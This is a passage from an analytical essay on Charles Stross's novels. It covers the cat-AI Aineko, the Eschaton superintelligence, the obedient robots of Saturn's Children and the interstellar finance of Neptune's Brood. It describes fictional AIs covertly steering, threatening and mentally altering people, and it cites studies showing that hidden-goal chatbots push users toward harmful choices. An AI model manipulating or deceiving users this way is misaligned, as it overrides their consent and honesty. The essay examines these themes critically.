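Aineko has more success with Manfred. The temple that holds Manfred's recording blocks unauthorised copying, so Aineko can't steal it. The cat arrives at Sirhan's home while Sirhan is at the temple talking to the recording. Rita calls for help, Sirhan blurts out that the cat is back, and the recording, which usually chooses to stay dead, decides to live again. Pamela remarks on the "huge coincidences". If Aineko timed its visit to produce this decision, it steered Manfred back to life.

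That alone would not make his choice invalid. Someone who invites two single friends to dinner also arranges a choice, but the friends can still go home. Manfred has much less freedom when he agrees to the copying. Aineko has said it won't leave until it gets what it needs, and he notices that he feels no urge to attack it, apparently because it has placed limits on his mind. The threat and the implanted inhibition undermine his consent far more than Aineko's ability to predict his answer. The copy would also remember agreeing but be unable to withdraw.

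The hidden alien message is a harder case because the secrecy seems to turn out well. Amber complains that things could have been different if Aineko had told her father. Aineko replies that the information would have been useless to him, and that she has the software now that she needs it. If Aineko kept quiet only for those reasons, this was ordinary secrecy. It was steering only if Aineko withheld the message to influence what the others did, perhaps by making itself indispensable. Either way, a good result doesn't settle Amber's complaint that Aineko took alien software aboard her ship without asking, because it put the crew at risk even if it judged the danger correctly.

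Later approval is no more reliable as a test. When Manfred and Pamela learn what Aineko claims to have done, she says that she feels used, and he agrees that she has good reason. They then walk off together, apparently glad to have another chance. They can welcome the reunion and still condemn how it came about. But Aineko made this Pamela, and nobody asked the Pamela who died whether she approved. The new Pamela is surprised to find that she remembers hating Manfred and no longer does. Aineko may have removed the hatred. Her approval is weak evidence because Aineko could edit her.

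Today's chatbots have nothing like Aineko's understanding of people, but their hidden goals already affect what users choose. Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), randomly assigned 233 people to discuss imaginary financial and emotional decisions with a neutral chatbot or one that secretly favoured a harmful option. In the financial cases, 36% moved towards the harmful option after talking to the neutral chatbot and 62% after talking to the manipulative one. In the emotional cases, the figures were 13% and 42%. Giving the manipulative chatbot a set of psychological tactics made little difference. A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, suggests that detailed knowledge of each person matters less than Stross imagined, at least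 so far. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added very little. That study measured open political argument, and neither experiment followed people through years of living with the same machine.

### A use for people

The Vile Offspring do far more damage than Aineko. They wreck the Earth and drive out its people, while Aineko harms one family and helps the refugees settle. The refugees can escape the Vile Offspring, who want matter and sunlight, by moving to cold, dim places with little of either. But Aineko is interested in the people themselves and can follow them. Even dying doesn't help. "Nobody stays dead these days," Pamela tells Manni, "least of all people who know Aineko." Aineko can rebuild anyone it remembers well enough.

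A superintelligence with a use for humans has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to control them. People protect cattle from wolves and disease, but they also decide when the cattle breed and die. The protection may end when the humans are no longer useful. Aineko says it no longer needs the Macxes, whose refusal to become more than human has limited their value as a hobby. It offers to let them go, but a mind under pressure to use every resource might have taken what they owned instead.

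Manfred can negotiate with Aineko because it is a single agent that wants something from him. Nobody can make the same bargain with a population of competing minds, because any mind that spared the humans' resources could lose ground to another that took them. But because Aineko is the family's only superintelligence, the Macxes have no independent way to check its story. A rival might have had a reason to tell them what the cat was doing.

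## The Eschaton, an AI that forbids time travel

The Eschaton, the superintelligence in *Singularity Sky* and *Iron Sunrise*, displays its only demand on monuments, whereas Aineko hides what it wants from the family it lives with. The Eschaton emerges from Earth's computer networks in the twenty-first century, and nine-tenths of the planet's roughly ten billion people vanish on a single day. It leaves a message explaining that it is descended from humans, exists in their future and is not their god. The message ends with a law: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

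A *causality violation* is an effect that comes before its cause, such as a message that arrives before anyone sends it. The Eschaton's historic light cone contains every place and time from which light could have reached it. Nothing in ordinary physics travels faster than light, so this includes everything that could have influenced the Eschaton. The law therefore forbids anyone to tamper with the Eschaton's past, but its wording leaves open where that past ends. It could cover only the events that led to the Eschaton's birth, which are a limited stretch of history, or the past of every moment the Eschaton lives through, in which case the protected region keeps growing at the speed of light.

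About a century later, people on the first starships discover where everybody went. The Eschaton had sent the missing people through wormholes to other planets, and one year into the past for every light year of distance. Penguin Random House describes colonies scattered over three thousand years and a thousand parsecs, or about 3,300 light years. A colony 100 light years away begins 100 years before the exodus, and its first radio signal reaches Earth on the day its founders left, so nobody can use radio to warn Earth before the exodus. But the exodus still created some of the danger that the law is meant to prevent, because colonists who invented an instantaneous drive in their fiftieth year could land on Earth 50 years before the Eschaton scattered anyone.

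The Eschaton forbids time travel but demands no worship, taxes or other obedience. Most of Earth's governments collapse after the exodus, and it does not replace them. By the time of the novels, Earth has some 15,000 self-governing communities, of which 900 belong to the United Nations. The Eschaton also leaves alone the secret police and hereditary dukes on other planets. Publishers Weekly, writing about *Singularity Sky*, says it "essentially rules the universe", which fairly describes its power but not its behavior.

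### How a fast reply can arrive before the question

Suppose a ship leaves Earth in year 0 at 0.6 of the speed of light. Under relativity, a moving clock runs at √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) of its normal rate, which is 0.8 at this speed. In year 10 by Earth's reckoning, the ship is six light years away and its clock shows 8 years. If Earth sends an instantaneous signal then, the crew receive it in ship-year 8.

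To the crew, however, the ship is at rest and Earth is receding at 0.6 of light speed, so Earth's clock runs slower than theirs. In ship-year 8, they calculate that the date on Earth is 0.8 × 8, or year 6.4. If they answer at once with their own instantaneous transmitter, the reply reaches Earth in year 6.4, more than three and a half years before the question was sent.

Neither side is wrong. Under relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. This causes no problems if no signal travels faster than light, but it does once signals are fast enough. If each signal travels at *k* times light speed, as measured by its sender, the reply arrives in year 10 × [0.8*k*/(*k* − 0.6)]².

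| Speed of both signals | Question reaches the ship in ship-year | Reply reaches Earth in year |
|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 20 | 40 |
| 3 times light speed | 10 | 10 |
| 4 times light speed | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Instantaneous | 8 | 6.4 |

With this ship, anything faster than three times light speed can carry a message into the past. If the ship moved at 90% of light speed, 1.6 times light speed would be enough.

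An author could avoid this problem by making every faster-than-light device work relative to one special state of rest, such as Earth's. The crew's reply would then be instantaneous by Earth's reckoning and arrive in year 10. But relativity has no such special state, so adding one changes the physics. Stross doesn't add one. His ships can travel faster than light without arriving before they left, but a navigator who chooses the wrong route can turn the drive into a time machine.

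In the discussion that Lebkowsky hosted, Stross described the Eschaton partly as a device for reconciling faster-than-light travel with general relativity, which he thought required causality to hold. But general relativity appears to allow some violations of causality. In 1949 the logician Kurt Gödel found that Einstein's equations allow a rotating universe in which a traveller can return to the moment of departure. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and his colleagues described a time machine made from a wormhole. If somebody takes one end on a ten-year round trip at 0.6 of light speed, that end ages only eight years, and anyone who then enters it comes out of the other end two years earlier. Stephen Hawking later conjectured that some undiscovered law of nature prevents all such machines. The novels have no such law, so the Eschaton has to prevent time travel itself.

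### Computing with time loops

The Eschaton owes its intelligence to time travel, which it forbids. In the novels, computers surpass humans by sending information into their own past. In *Time Travel and Computing*, Moravec (1991) worked out what such a machine could do. He imagined a component called a negative time delay, which outputs a signal a fixed time before the signal goes in.

One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. He connects a negative delay to a simple box that does the following:

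1. The box receives a route and measures its length.
2. If the route is within a chosen limit, the box puts out the same route. If the route is too long, it puts out the next one on a list of all possible routes.
3. The negative delay carries the output back in time, where it becomes the route that the box received in step 1.

The route going in must be identical to the route coming out, because they are the same signal. The box leaves a route unchanged only if it is within the length limit, so the route that appears is short enough. The box checks only that route. If no route is short enough, the machine cannot settle on one, and the user learns that the limit is too low.

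A computer checking a billion routes a second would need almost ten million years to try every route through 25 cities. Real programs use shortcuts and do far better, but no known shortcut stays fast for every large list of cities. In 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved that, under one standard model of time loops, a computer using such a loop could efficiently solve any problem that an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include perfect play in generalised versions of games such as Hex.

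The weakness of a time-loop computer is that a breakdown can also keep history consistent. *Simple time loops* (Moravec, 1998) lists mysterious component failure among the ways a paradoxical circuit might behave. If a random route has one chance in a million billion of being good enough, and the machine has one chance in a million of breaking down, a breakdown may be the more likely outcome. The machine would therefore have to be extremely reliable to solve hard problems.

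### Why the Eschaton needs a law

Anyone else who built such a computer could become as capable as the Eschaton. An established superintelligence can usually deal with a newcomer because it has more resources and a head start. Neither advantage helps against a time traveller, who can attack before the Eschaton exists. *Books : reviews* describes the Eschaton as nervous that somebody might edit it out of existence.

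Whether that could happen depends on how time travel works. Under the *self-consistency principle*, associated with the Russian physicist Igor Novikov, an event can occur only if it is consistent with its own consequences. A time traveller can take part in the past but can't change it. Moravec wrote that "you will never succeed in preventing your own birth", because some odd coincidence or accident will always stop you.

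If the principle holds, nobody can erase the Eschaton, because its existence means that every attempt must have failed. It could still have reasons for the law. A rival with a time-loop computer could harm it in the future, which is not yet settled. Some accident must also make attempts on its past fail, and the Eschaton may prefer to arrange a small one, such as a fault in a ship's engine, rather than risk an exploding star.

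Moravec also described a version in which history can change. A message sent to the past alters everything that follows, including the decision to send it, which alters the message, and so on until history stops changing. The simplest stable history is one in which nobody sends a message. Moravec called this Niven's Law, after the science fiction writer Larry Niven. In such a universe, every working time machine threatens the history that contains the Eschaton, so the Eschaton is safe only if nobody else uses one. Its ban on time travel makes most sense in this version, and its fear of having its history edited suggests Stross had something like this in mind.

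### The fleet that tried to arrive early

The New Republic is a colony whose founders came mostly from Eastern Europe and remembered the economic collapse that followed communism. The Eschaton had left many of its colonies *cornucopia machines*, which build objects molecule by molecule from stored patterns. After a civil war, the winning side destroyed the Republic's last cornucopia machine and held most technology to the level of the 1890s so that everybody would keep a place in society. When a strange fleet called the Festival arrives at one of its outlying planets, Rochard's World, the Republic treats this as an invasion.

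The capital is forty light years away, so a relief force would normally arrive long after the enemy had dug in. The admirals plan to jump four thousand years into the future and loop back, reaching the planet just after the Festival does. They hope the Eschaton will not punish such a small violation.

Two people on the flagship want to stop them. Rachel Mansour works for the United Nations, which knows that the Eschaton has responded to earlier violations with asteroid-scale impacts and artificial supernovae. A supernova would also endanger nearby systems, and many worlds might have to evacuate. Martin Springfield is an engineer the Republic hired to upgrade its engines. For ten years he has also taken money from the Eschaton, which he knows as Herman. He adds a sixteen-microsecond error to the drive software, which makes the fleet arrive slightly late.

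The fleet would have lost anyway, because the Festival's automated guard ships release self-copying robots that eat the Republic's warships. Stross modelled the expedition on the Russian Baltic Fleet, which sailed 29,000 kilometres in 1904 and 1905 before the Japanese destroyed it at Tsushima.

Martin's instructions are to make the plan look unworkable, so that the Republic will blame the method. This steering has to be covert, because it would fail if the admirals knew about it. It also kills far fewer people than a supernova. The Eschaton's public threat is to punish whole regions for what one government does. This holds innocent people hostage, but it is efficient, because every neighbour has a reason to police the others and Rachel's employers enforce the Eschaton's law without being asked or paid.

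### The Festival and the price of nothing

The Festival is a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds that repairs and extends the flow of information between the stars. It announces itself on Rochard's World by dropping telephones from orbit. It offers whoever picks one up anything they want in exchange for telling it something it doesn't know. In the discussion Lebkowsky hosted, Stross said that his first draft had no Festival and didn't work. He took the idea from Edinburgh in August, when performers from all over the world overrun the city.

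Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, offers a political essay and asks for a cornucopia machine. Within days, people no longer need to work for anybody. If each machine takes a day to copy itself, one becomes a million in less than three weeks. Landlords and employers lose their hold over people who can make their own food, and the government loses its soldiers. Rubenstein's revolution also fails, because people who have everything see no use for a duke or a revolutionary committee.

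This economic shock is almost the opposite of the one in *Accelerando*, where superior minds make the things people need too expensive. The Festival makes those things free, and the obligations people had built around scarcity collapse. Many of those obligations were oppressive, but they also told people what to do each day and whom to turn to for help. Safety becomes scarce, since a machine that makes bread also makes weapons. Some wishes go badly even without enemies. The planet's governor asks to be a boy again and have adventures, and comes to regret it.

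Something similar has happened on a small scale. In 1952 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp described how missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. Men had owned the stone axes, and women and children had to ask to borrow them. The men got the stone from trading partners at yearly gatherings. The missionaries gave axes to women and young people too, and older men were soon borrowing from people who used to borrow from them. The trading partnerships weakened and the gatherings lost much of their appeal. The steel axes weren't the only cause of harm, since colonisation was hurting the Yir Yoront in other ways, but these better tools did undermine a society organised around stone axes.

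Earth goes through a similar shock after the exodus. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), in a review of *Iron Sunrise*, says that the people left behind endured a period of chaos and then found that cornucopia machines let them do without economic systems and government. That suggests people can survive unlimited goods if they have time to adjust. Rochard's World gets two centuries of technology in about a week, and when the Festival moves on, some survivors choose to live under the old regime again. The Eschaton does not intervene in any of this, because the Festival has not violated causality.

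### *Iron Sunrise* and the end of the series

The second novel begins when somebody uses a causality-violating weapon on the star of a colony called Moscow, a crime that the law should have prevented. The title refers to iron because a star gets no energy from fusing it. Once the core has turned to iron, it can no longer hold up the layers above, and they fall inwards and rebound in an explosion.

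Moscow's defence system automatically launches planet-killing missiles at the presumed attacker, New Dresden, which is innocent. The missiles travel slower than light, which leaves years to call them off. Moscow's surviving ambassadors hold the abort codes, but an assassin is killing them one by one. Rachel has to keep enough of them alive to send the codes.

The ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that wants to replace the Eschaton with its own unborn god, caused the explosion. Stross told Lebkowsky's readers to expect Nietzschean space Nazis, and the blogger elfs, in *Iron Sunrise, By Charlie Stross*, described them as Nazis with "some kind of negotiated relationship to a Lovecraftian dark god". The law exists to stop exactly such rivals, and their success at Moscow shows that the Eschaton is not all-powerful. The case also exposes a flaw in punishing people with supernovae. An exploding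 star looks much the same whether the Eschaton, a neighbour or a terrorist is responsible, so survivors may take revenge on the wrong planet.

Stross wrote no third Eschaton novel. In 2010 he explained on his blog that mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the setting broken. *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), a reader's notes on the series, reports from a later post that he had painted himself into a corner. He published the outline of an abandoned sequel, *Space Pirates of KPMG*, in which unpaid sailors from the New Republic turn to violent piracy and clash with subtler pirates who audit a ship's cargo and profit from price differences at its destination.

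*Books : reviews* found several enormous coincidences in *Iron Sunrise* and excused them because the Eschaton could have arranged them all. Any sequel could use that excuse only so often before readers stopped worrying about the characters, since the heroes hardly matter if the Eschaton can fix anything. If its power is limited, the story needs a reason for each failure.

### Is a selfish ruler with one rule safer?

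*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world government, a dictator or a machine. The Vile Offspring are the opposite, many competing minds with no one above them.

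The Eschaton is probably a singleton, though not a secure one. It passes the second test more easily than the first. It has no interest in taxes, but it once assigned nine billion people to new planets, which shows extensive control over territory. Bostrom expressly allowed that a singleton could be a machine that stays almost undetectable and enforces only a few background conditions. The Eschaton's ability to prevent threats is less certain, because the ReMastered destroyed a star with the technology it forbids.

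The best argument for an AI that forbids time travel is that deterrence wouldn't stop people from using time travel as a weapon. Nuclear deterrence works, when it does, because a country can still retaliate after an attack. A civilisation that an enemy has erased from history can't retaliate, so if history could be changed, everyone who could build a time machine would have a strong reason to strike first. Treaties would be hopeless, since a single cheat could remove the other signatories before they signed. The Eschaton's law protects humans from this arms race, even if that is not why it exists.

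A narrow rule also has advantages over a benevolent ruler. People can obey it without understanding the Eschaton's mind or sharing its values. A benevolent superintelligence with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare could impose its mistake on every part of life. But because the rule is narrow, the Eschaton ignores most suffering. It doesn't free the New Republic's subjects or protect Rochard's World from the Festival's more dangerous companions.

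But narrowness and selfishness are separate qualities, and most of the advantages come from narrowness. A kind ruler could also ban only weapons that destroy planets and leave everything else to the inhabitants. Selfishness makes the Eschaton somewhat more predictable, because it will have a reason to protect its origin as long as somebody might attack it. That gives it a lasting reason to restrain humans, but not to keep them alive.

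Self-interest can't explain why the Eschaton spared humans. Killing them all would have been the surest way to stop them from building time machines, and an agent that can remove nine billion people in a day could presumably have done it. Instead it found them habitable planets and gave many of them machines to live on. It may care about people a little, or it may have some use for them that it hasn't announced. It employs human agents such as Martin, but doesn't seem to need them. LessWrong's *Singleton* points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation at all and may wipe one out on coming to power. Humans in these novels therefore depend for their safety on a motive that none of them can inspect, and the published law gives them no rights against the Eschaton.

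If that motive changed, the colonists would have very little protection. Bostrom observed that when an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can invade, and better-run countries provide an example to copy. None of this works against a singleton, which might also keep its power for ever. The colonists could try to hide, but the Eschaton knows where they are because it chose their planets. They could remove it only by changing the past, which would bring on the punishment they were trying to escape. If the change worked, it might also erase them, since their colonies exist only because the Eschaton sent people there.

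## Robot societies after human extinction, and money between the stars

Unlike the Eschaton, which is still around to enforce its law, the humans in *Saturn's Children* died out centuries ago, along with nearly all other complex life, but robots are still compelled to obey them. The machines have built the solar system that earlier science fiction imagined, with floating cities on Venus and laboratories on frozen Eris. In *Thank God it's Friday*, the Scottish novelist MacLeod (2009) enjoyed the book but called its society "ethically revolting" because most of the inhabitants are slaves.

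### How the robots learned to obey

Nobody in this future ever worked out how to design a mind from scratch, so the robots' makers copied the human brain. In *Response, Part 2*, Stross (2009) explained that no singularity can happen in this setting, and called the robots "emulations of human consciousness". Such a mind has no list of rules to which an engineer could add a law, so the makers had to train it to obey. They raised one original of each model, conditioned it, and copied it.

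The heroine, Freya Nakamichi-47, is a copy of Rhea, whose makers designed her as a sexual companion for humans and made her adore them so that she would obey. Freya first woke a century after the last human died, so she has never met one, but she still pines for one. If a man gave her an order, she would want to carry it out.

The conditioning is based on the laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov set out in a 1942 story. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would harm a human, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. The review blog Spontaneous Derivation (2008) describes the effect of these laws as the only distinct difference between robot and human psychology, and as what drives the story.

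The robots stayed obedient after humans died out because every copy inherits its original's training, and a robot that loves its absent masters has little wish to be cured. The few robots who own the others also profit from leaving the conditioning alone. Human law, which classed robots as property, survived too, because the last human's death left nobody with the authority to free them.

### Companies that own robots, and robots that own companies

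A robot can't own anything under the old law, but a company can, because the law counts it as a person. A robot that controls a company can therefore use it to buy other robots. The rich robots who do this call themselves aristos. They can also fit a slave with an override chip that makes it follow orders regardless of what it wants.

The economist DeLong (2009), in *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*, explained how this changes the effect of Asimov's second law. Robots need not obey other robots, but they apparently must obey "persons", including companies owned by other robots. A robot can therefore ignore an order an aristo gives as an individual, but must obey the same order from the aristo's company as if a human had given it.

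DeLong compared this with what American judges did to the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress passed after the Civil War to protect former slaves from their former masters. It promised every "person" due process and equal protection, and the courts extended both to companies. The law professor Adam Winkler writes in *We the Corporations* (2018) that by 1912 the Supreme Court had decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of companies and 28 about the rights of Black Americans. Stross replied that he hadn't known about any of this and would have made more of the irony if he had.

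Stross did intend a different political joke. In the same reply, he said the title comes from a book by a British libertarian, and that the setting might look like a libertarian utopia because somebody has engineered the right libertarians to live in it. The earlier *Saturn's Children* (1995), by the politician Alan Duncan and the journalist Dominic Hobson, argued that the state devours liberty. Stross's robots have hardly any state, but they lose their liberty to private owners.

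A free robot in this society is owned only by her own company. This gives her roughly what the uploaded lobsters of *Accelerando* wanted, but she loses her freedom if the company goes bankrupt. Freya was built as a companion for humans, who are now extinct, so there is little demand for her and she gets by on menial jobs. An aristo can spread its property over many companies and let one fail, but Freya can't divide her one body among several companies.

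Opponents of legal rights for machines can find support here. The computer scientist Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that giving legal responsibility to anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would make it "just a vector of power for capital". Whoever could afford the most artificial persons would have the most power. The aristos rule this way, but through companies, in a society that has never recognised a robot as a person. Denying robots personhood didn't prevent the abuse, and it left the victims with no standing to complain. Bryson adds that corporations aren't people either. A law based on that principle would have stopped the aristos, but it would also have taken away Freya's only means of owning herself.

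### Why a living human would be a weapon

An aristo needs a chip or a deed of ownership for each slave, but a living human would need neither, because every robot with the old conditioning, aristos included, would obey him and probably be glad to. Whoever raised that human and told him what to say would control everybody within earshot, and perhaps everybody who received a broadcast.

The plot of *Saturn's Children* depends on this. Freya offends an aristo, has to flee Venus, and takes a job carrying an illegal package from Mercury to Mars, hidden in a statuette of a black bird. Rival factions want the means to grow a human, and a police force hunts down forbidden biology to stop them. The human would not need to be clever or ambitious, and a child would be even more useful because he would believe whatever his keepers taught him.

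The robots' inability to refuse a human, designed as a safety measure, has become the most dangerous thing in the solar system. Its designers assumed that there would always be many humans, who would keep an eye on one another. A robot that obeys anyone gets contradictory orders when eight billion people are alive, but a lone survivor could command every robot without being contradicted.

The measure also failed to save the species. Freya doesn't know exactly why humans died out, but it wasn't a robot revolt. If they had too few children, perfectly obedient machines could have let it happen without breaking any of Asimov's laws, which protect only people who already exist.

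Asimov knew that the definition of "human" was a weak point in his Laws of Robotics. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots asked to judge which humans most deserve obedience choose themselves. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots of one planet recognise only people with the local accent as human. Stross's robots get round the law with paperwork, which is more plausible than either of Asimov's versions because judges have already extended "person" to cover corporations.

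A defender of obedience can argue, largely correctly, that the fault lies in who holds the controls. If the makers had built robots to obey one accountable authority, to check who was speaking, and to stop obeying when that authority ceased to exist, a boy in a laboratory on Eris would have no power over anyone, and the disaster in the plot would be avoided. But somebody would still have to guard the controls, which would be more worth stealing the more minds they governed. In *Neptune's Brood*, many governments have tried a version of this. The narrator, held by pirates who have a working slave chip despite such restrictions, remarks in a passage quoted by Bureau 42 that one "tends to be a government monopoly, much like other forms of violence".

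Designers could limit the damage by building machines that stop when an authorised person tells them to, instead of machines that do whatever that person wants. Such machines would be much less useful to a thief. Somebody who stole the stop command could paralyse the solar system but could not raise an army. This change would not address Freya's other complaint, that somebody designed her to be in love.

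### Fast, medium and slow money

*Neptune's Brood* takes place around AD 7000, when descendants of these robots have settled many star systems. They call themselves human, and their bodies are made of mechanocytes, artificial cells far tougher than living ones. They have brought *Homo sapiens* back from extinction three times, without much lasting success, and call the species the Fragile.

Stross has long thought that only such creatures could settle space. The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks* describes a talk in Washington in which he asked why nobody had tried colonising the Gobi Desert first. He said that people would have to change themselves to suit space, ultimately becoming robots, rather than terraform planets. That left the question of who would pay. P2P Foundation's *Charles Stross on Slow, Fast, and Very Long-Term Cryptocurrencies* reprints his answer, in which humanity's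 heirs use three kinds of money.

*Fast money* is cash that a planet's government issues and people spend on everyday things. It is useless in another star system because it might lose all its value before anyone could spend it there. *Medium money* measures the value of things that last for decades or centuries, such as buildings, space elevators and half-terraformed planets. Property is impractical for small purchases, but it holds its value when cash does not. *Slow money* is a digital currency for payments between stars, backed by the debts that new colonies take on when they are founded. One payment takes years or decades to settle.

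Slow money exists because starships are expensive and slow. In Stross's account, a single mission costs at least a year's output of a solar system, which he put at around $50 trillion in today's terms. World output when he wrote, in 2014, was nearer $80 trillion. The ships typically travel at 1% of the speed of light and would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. No physical goods are worth sending that far, so star systems trade information by laser, including the uploaded minds of people who want to move.

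### A payment over ten light years

A digital coin is a string of numbers, so a dishonest buyer can send the same coin to two sellers. On one planet, a bank catches this by keeping a list of coins already spent. Sellers in different star systems, though, might not hear of each other for decades. Stross's solution is to have a bank in a third star system sign every payment. He based it loosely on Digicash, the cryptographer David Chaum's system from the 1990s.

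Stross gives the resulting speed limit as a third of the speed of light but doesn't list the messages in order. The limit might come from three crossings, as in the following example. Suppose a colony called Ash wants to pay Birch 1,000 slow dollars for a copy of an engineer's mind. The notary bank is at Cedar, and the three systems are all ten light years from each other.

| Year | What happens |
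|---|---|
| 0 | Ash signs the coins over to Birch and sends them by laser |
| 10 | Birch receives them, adds its own signature and forwards them to Cedar |
| 20 | Cedar checks that nobody has spent these coins before, signs, and sends its confirmation to Birch and Ash |
| 30 | Birch can spend the money, and Ash has its receipt |

The money has moved ten light years in thirty years. If Ash had also sent the coins to a fourth system, Cedar would have signed whichever copy reached it first and rejected the other. Distance makes the notary hard to corrupt, since a bribe or threat from Ash would take ten years to arrive. The limit of one third of the speed of light holds here only if the notary is at least as far from Birch as Ash is. A notary near Birch would be much quicker, but also much easier for Birch to coerce.

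The characters call the coins bitcoins. Stross was writing in 2011, when few people had heard of the real Bitcoin, and he wanted a name that suggested digital money. Bitcoin itself would not work between stars. The network adds a page to a shared ledger about every ten minutes, and computers all over it have to agree on each page, which would already be awkward between Earth and Mars.

Delay makes slow money stable, because no panic can spread faster than light, but it also ties up a great deal of wealth. A system that pays out a million slow dollars a year, with each payment taking thirty years, always has thirty million in transit that nobody can use. The narrator admits that slow money is always on the edge of a *liquidity* crisis, a shortage of money that people can spend immediately. Economic Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles. Neptune's Brood* (2016) describes this as the beginnings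 of an interesting critique of liquidity itself. In the novel, wealth survives for millennia in a form that people can't sell at once, whereas ordinary finance prizes assets that they can.

### Debts that only new colonies can repay

A starship carries a skeleton crew. When they arrive, they build a laser beacon and start buying the skills they lack by bringing in uploaded specialists, for whom they make new bodies. The colony already owes the cost of the ship, and it borrows more to hire these specialists. It has to repay in slow money, but it has almost nothing to sell that anybody ten light years away would want.

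An indebted colony can, however, build a starship of its own. Suppose it owes its parent 100 units. It spends 100 units' worth of its own labour and materials on founding a daughter colony, which signs a promise to repay that amount. The first colony settles its debt by giving this promise to its parent. The daughter now owes 100 units to a grandparent it has never dealt with, and the easiest way to clear that debt is to found a colony too. In the novel's words, this passes "the liability ever onward into the deep future".

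The grandparent has exchanged a claim on one distant system for a claim on a more distant one, without receiving any goods. It can spend the new claim because other systems accept it as payment for designs, news and skilled minds. Stross compares this to the way banks use loans as backing for new money. The arrangement works as long as everybody expects the newest colonies to pay, or to find somebody else who will.

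A colony that founds two daughters clears its debt and makes a profit, so the system rewards growth, but that growth can't continue forever. If each colony founded two daughters within a thousand years and then stopped, every generation would be twice as large as the last, while the number of stars within reach would grow only with the cube of the distance. At 1% of the speed of light, and with the density of stars near the Sun, the colonies would run out of new stars in less than 20,000 years. The last generation would hold all the debt and have no new colonies to pass it to.

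Low interest keeps the burden bearable. The narrator gives the rate as 0.001% and says that it really mounts up over a few centuries. If she means 0.001% a year, a debt would grow by only 0.3% in three centuries and take nearly 70,000 years to double. At 0.001% a day it would triple in three centuries, which fits her remark much better.

### The fraud

Krina Alizond-114, the narrator, studies the history of accountancy, particularly a swindle called the FTL (faster-than-light) fraud. Boing Boing's *Stross's Neptune's Brood* (2013) describes it as a kind of Ponzi scheme that uses rumours of a faster-than-light drive. A working drive would ruin slow money, whose value depends on nothing being able to outrun it. Anyone who believes the rumour therefore has a reason to sell slow money cheaply or pay for a share in the drive. A victim who questions the supposed inventors from ten light years away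 waits twenty years for an answer, which may be another lie.

The biggest case is Atlantis, a colony supposedly founded to develop such a drive, according to the Kirkus review of *Neptune's Brood*. It went silent two thousand years before the main story, and two expeditions that went to look for it were never heard from again. Its slow-money debt survived, for whoever could claim it. The swindlers relied on lenders treating a colony as a debtor that will last for millennia, despite having no practical way to check on it. A ship would take a thousand years to travel ten light years.

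Krina's mother, Sondra, is one of the swindlers, and her fortune comes from the crime. Krina and her missing sister Ana each hold half of the Atlantis Carnet, a financial document that gives access to part of the proceeds. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Neptune's Brood by Charles Stross* says that Krina's half was stolen from Sondra's own bank. Strange Horizons describes the halves as two parts of an unfinished transfer. In the example above, this would be a payment that had left Ash but never got its last signature. Whoever joins the halves can complete the transfer and keep the money, so Sondra sends an assassin after her daughters.

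### Graeber and debts that nobody agreed to

Stross was halfway through his first draft when he read *Debt: The First 5,000 Years* (2011) by the anthropologist David Graeber, and he threw out half of what he had written. Graeber argued that anthropologists have never found a society that bartered until it invented money, though economics textbooks often say that people did so. In small communities people remember what their neighbours owe them, and barter appears mostly among strangers or after a monetary system collapses.

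Graeber also distinguished a debt from other obligations by its exact amount. A debt of 100 units can be sold to a third person, but a favour between neighbours can't, because it has no price. Stross applies this to families. Sondra made Krina by copying and altering herself, and Krina was born owing the cost, with interest, which she worked for decades to pay off. Strange Horizons notes how calmly she talks about this, as someone who has never known another system might. Colonists are in much the same position, since those born in a colony owe for a ship that set out centuries before them.

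In a libertarian review of *Neptune's Brood*, Stoddard (2013) admired Stross's knowledge of banking but objected to two of the novel's claims: that debt is slavery, and that any society which enforces debts will have a repressive government. He argued that if this were true, a free society could have no borrowing or capital markets. His objection holds for ordinary debts, since somebody who borrows to open a shop has chosen the bargain and can usually go bankrupt. It is much weaker for Krina's debt, because she didn't exist when Sondra incurred it, and a society could ban debts of that kind and still have banks.

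Krina meets one alternative in the novel, a society of communist squid who share information about one another so fully that they can manage without prices. Stoddard credited Stross with giving the squid a way to find out who needs what, since most fictional communism simply assumes unlimited goods. The squid are like Graeber's villagers with better communications. Creditors ten light years apart, by contrast, know almost nothing about each other, so they need exact sums and signatures.

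Graeber ended his book by calling for a general cancellation of debts, like those the kings of ancient Mesopotamia proclaimed. No ruler in *Neptune's Brood* could do that for more than one star system. Stross wanted an ending that rejected inherited debt altogether, but he couldn't find one that wasn't preachy, and he ran out of time. In the published version, a new technology destroys slow money but still allows travel between the stars, so nobody has to decide whether the debts were just.

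### Krugman on interest and time

*The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010) is about how interest should work between stars. Krugman wrote it in 1978, as a young economist, and later said he did so to cheer himself up. He called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". He and Stross discussed the future on stage at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention in Montreal, though Stross doesn't mention the paper in his account of the novel.

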